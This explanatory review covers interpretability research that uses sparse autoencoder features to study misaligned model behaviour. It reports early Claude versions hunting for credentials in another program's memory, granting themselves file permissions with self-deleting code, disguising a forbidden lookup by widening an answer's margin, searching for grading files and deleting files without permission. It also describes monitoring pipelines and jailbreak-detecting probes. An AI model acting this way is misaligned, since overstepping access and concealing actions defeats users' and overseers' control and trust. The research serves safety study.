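*Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025) reports similar features in Llama and Qwen models, from a project that began separately and stopped when the researchers learned of OpenAI's work. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examines the features whose activation had fallen the most. It identifies several helpful-assistant features among them and shows by the same method that these promote aligned behaviour.

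The OpenAI team also tested how much it could have found without the 44 questions. When it compared activations on the retraining data alone, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100, so an investigator might have noticed them by reading the labels. But the steering test requires a behaviour to grade, and the team doesn't know how well the test would work if nobody had identified one.

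Once the team knew which feature to watch, it could detect a problem early. The toxic persona feature became more active when 5% of the retraining data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers first appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The team calls this a relatively straightforward case because the behaviour was known and easy to grade, and the brief retraining had changed little else.

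Later studies can be less open to unexpected findings. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) starts with the 200 features that increased most in each domain, then selects among them by hand, prioritising those with labels about jailbreaks, harmful content, deception and sarcasm, in line with the earlier findings. This is reasonable in a follow-up, but it could easily discard an important feature with an innocuous label.

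### Comparing good and bad completions

The approach above needs a version of the model from before the problem arose, and the features that changed most may not be the ones that cause the behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, avoid both difficulties by studying a single model on prompts to which it sometimes responds well and sometimes badly. For a given completion, the score of feature direction $d_i$ at token $t$ of the prompt is

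$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

This is the attribution score for mean ablation, where $a_t$ is the activation, $\bar{a}$ is its average over many prompts, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss. The loss is lower when the completion is more probable. The researchers subtract the good completion's score from the bad one's, then average over tokens and pairs.

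Suppose an activation is 2 units above average along some direction, and the slope of the loss is −0.3 for the bad completion and 0.1 for the good one. The scores are 0.6 and −0.2, a difference of 0.8 in favour of the bad completion. Both completions follow the same prompt, so the activations on the prompt are identical, and comparing which features are active there would not distinguish the completions. The whole difference comes from the gradients. The formula leaves out the SAE's encoder, so the dictionary serves only as a list of about two million directions to try.

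Dupre la Tour and Mossing applied this to two models. One had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become broadly misaligned, and they used 35 pairs of its completions. The other sometimes validated a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, and they used 148 pairs. In each case, they steered with the 100 highest-scoring features and with the 100 features whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one. More of the highest-scoring features affected the behaviour, and their average effect was larger.

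The same feature came first in both cases. It promotes tokens such as "outrage" and "screaming" and is most active on political argument. Steering with it makes the model's writing aggressive, so the researchers called it the "provocative" feature. It increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other feature they tested. Validating a user's beliefs seems to have little to do with outrage, so researchers probably wouldn't have built a dataset to look for a common cause. The overlap was obvious because both cases used the same dictionary. Researchers could also have learned a direction for each behaviour from the labelled completions and found that the two were similar, but only if they had thought to compare them.

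This method uses a dataset from the start, but the dataset is much easier to make than Wang and colleagues' templates for indirect objects. The model generates the contrasting examples, which don't have to match word for word. The researcher only needs to recognise the behaviour well enough to sort the completions.

### Single transcripts from Claude

Anthropic has investigated individual transcripts more directly. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners, describes a case where a user asked an early version to fix a bug and submit a signed change to the code. The model lacked the necessary credentials and said so. The user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the file system for credentials and finally tried to extract them from another program's memory.

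A feature related to security risks was active during the search. Another for unsafe or risky code peaked when the model proposed reading the memory, and a third for persisting after failure was active after each error. Anthropic speculates that the drive to achieve the user's goal outweighed the model's assessment of the risk.

Steering with the feature for unsafe code had a less obvious effect. Subtracting it reduced the search for credentials, because the model used ordinary methods instead. Adding a moderate amount also reduced the search, because the model called the task unsafe and refused. In some other cases, a moderate increase made the misbehaviour more common and a larger one made it rarer. The label "unsafe and risky code" is consistent with all these results, so the researchers couldn't have predicted from it whether strengthening the feature would make the model safer. They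 could also have drawn the wrong conclusion if they had tested only one strength.

The features sometimes added information that the transcript didn't contain. In one case, an early version of the model gave itself file permissions that it wasn't supposed to have, using code that deleted itself afterwards. A comment in the code gave a plausible reason for the deletion, to keep later file comparisons clean, but features for strategic manipulation and concealment were active at the time. In another case, reading the transcript was enough to discover the deception. A search that was accidentally too broad returned an answer that the model had been told not to look up. The model submitted the answer with a widened margin of error, and it wrote in its reasoning that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

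No concerning features were active when the model wrote that search, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the search was an accident. This is weaker evidence than an active feature would be, since features can fail to fire where their labels imply they should. Besides SAE features, Anthropic used emotion vectors, which it derived by contrasting activations on stories about characters feeling different emotions. In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) points out that the system card doesn't report both sets of results for the episodes most relevant to alignment, which leaves two hypotheses open about what the internal evidence reflects.

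To study destructive actions beyond a single transcript, Anthropic cut off recorded coding sessions just before the model did something like deleting files without permission, then had the model continue from that point many times. The researchers steered these continuations with SAE features, emotion vectors and persona vectors (directions for personality traits). Adding vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Directions for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect.

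Hardly anyone would have predicted that, yet the emotion vectors come from concepts that people chose in advance. Researchers can therefore make unexpected discoveries with supervised methods too, by trying many familiar concepts to see which ones matter. An even simpler method, searching the training data for key phrases, helped to explain why some of the behaviours arose. It sometimes turned up examples that had directly reinforced the behaviour, whereas Anthropic found it difficult to attribute changes during training to particular features.

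### Too many features to read

Anthropic also used features to search a large number of transcripts for problems during the training of Mythos Preview. The researchers listed concepts such as deception and distress, and an automated pipeline built contrasting pairs of texts to identify the matching features. They also added features they had noticed in individual transcripts. The system flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. It then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups in which, for example, the model was only reading about the concept. In one remaining transcript, the model had searched for files that specified how its work would be graded. The researchers hadn't known about this episode, but they had chosen most of the search concepts in advance.

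In a research update from June 2026, Anthropic says that its investigations typically start with a worrying transcript, from which researchers pick out important features. They can then use those features to monitor other transcripts or build attribution graphs. Picking out the important features is difficult because so many are active. If 100 features are active on each token, a transcript of 1,000 tokens has 100,000 feature activations, many of them related to syntax or word choice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists attribution graphs and SAE features among its practical tools for investigating behaviour. According to the June update, the researchers used contrasting prompts in that work to isolate the relevant groups of features.

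The update proposes training an SAE on the average activation over a whole conversation turn, so that a turn of any length has one set of active features. In one example, a model says that the highest number below 100 without a 9 is 95. The most active features of an ordinary SAE concerned numerical reasoning, while the new SAE had a feature for incorrect answers to number puzzles. A language model judge preferred the new features as a description of a turn 77% of the time. They were less useful for identifying which of ten turns they came from, with 74% accuracy against 95% for the ordinary features, because they omit specific words.

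Natural language autoencoders are an alternative to SAEs for finding unexpected behaviour. Anthropic has trained them to convert an activation into a written explanation and then reconstruct the activation from the text. In the audit of Opus 4.6, they revealed cases where the model represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. The researchers checked the findings with independent methods.

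### Important features without circuits

The main investigations differ in how much data they needed to select features:

| Investigation | Data used to select features | Test | Possible simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 44 prompts, with models from before and after retraining | steering with 1,000 features | reading a reasoning model's written reasoning |
| Misaligned completions | 35 pairs | steering with 100 features | learning a direction from the pairs |
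| Undesirable validation | 148 pairs | steering with 100 features | learning a direction from the pairs |
| Search for credentials | one transcript | steering at several strengths | reading the transcript |
| Monitoring of training | contrasting pairs for listed concepts | manual review of transcripts | training linear probes on the pairs |

Only the search for credentials began with a single transcript and no comparison set. The simpler methods might have missed some of what the SAEs found. For example, a reader of the transcript can see what the model did to find credentials, but not that a representation of risk was active and could make the model refuse.

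None of these investigations produced a circuit. They identified important features, and usually tested them, but didn't trace how those features were activated or how they changed the answer. Wang and colleagues say circuits may be needed to understand these steps. Anthropic refers to a "guilt/refusal circuit" that can override a transgressive action, but it infers the circuit from the effects of steering. Arora and colleagues came closer with the dangerous medical advice, where ADAG traced groups of neurons, but they used 150 variations of the prompt.

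### A task where simple probes did better

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a disappointing result with SAEs. They wanted to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, including prompts with jailbreaks. They compared a linear probe on the model's activations with probes on one or more SAE features, training them on some kinds of jailbreak and testing them on others. They expected the SAE probes to generalise better, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

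Even on the new jailbreaks, the linear probe scored above 0.999, where 1 means that it ranked every harmful prompt above every harmless one. Probes that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 features, they did well on prompts like those in training but clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than those trained on the original activations, so the SAE had discarded relevant information.

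The features did help the team find a mistake in its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected such differences before the final comparison, and these corrections also helped the linear probes. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found problems of this kind about as well without SAEs, for example by looking at the general texts that most strongly activate a linear probe.

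Smith and colleagues decided to give basic research on SAEs a lower priority, but they remain hopeful about some uses of SAEs, particularly investigating mysterious failures.

### Known and unknown concepts

*Position* (Peng, Movva et al., 2025) argues that the positive and negative results concern different tasks. Detecting harmful intent or steering a model towards a chosen subject requires specifying the concept first. Linear probes and other supervised methods are well suited to such tasks, but they can't list concepts that nobody has thought of. *Position* calls a concept "unknown" if the researcher couldn't have named it as the answer to their question, even if the concept itself is familiar. Sarcasm in the study of emergent misalignment is an example.

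Some researchers who treat features only as leads argue that unreliable features do less harm in discovery, because researchers can check the resulting hypothesis without them. Movva and colleagues studied questions such as which concepts predict engagement with news headlines, and found that SAEs generated more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or direct prompting of a language model. This is a proper comparison with other discovery methods, but it concerns patterns in text rather than the mechanisms of a model.

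The distinction explains much of the conflict. Smith and colleagues tested a known concept with plenty of labelled data, whereas the OpenAI team was looking for one it couldn't name. The distinction also suggests that Anthropic should compare its monitoring features with linear probes, since most of the concepts were chosen in advance.

However, results on known concepts are also evidence of how useful a dictionary is for discovery. Harmful intent was easy to find with a linear probe, but no single feature captured it well. If it had been the unknown cause of some strange behaviour, an investigator reading a list of active features might never have thought of it. Kantamneni and colleagues' result is a further difficulty, because finding an unsuspected flaw in a dataset is a form of discovery, and they did it without SAEs.

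Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers will consider tasks with known concepts more important, and they don't rule out SAEs becoming competitive on those tasks. Their position gives a good reason to keep using SAEs for exploration, but it doesn't show that SAEs are better for exploration than an activation verbaliser, a large set of emotion vectors or a careful reading of the transcript. The investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic weren't designed to compare these methods.
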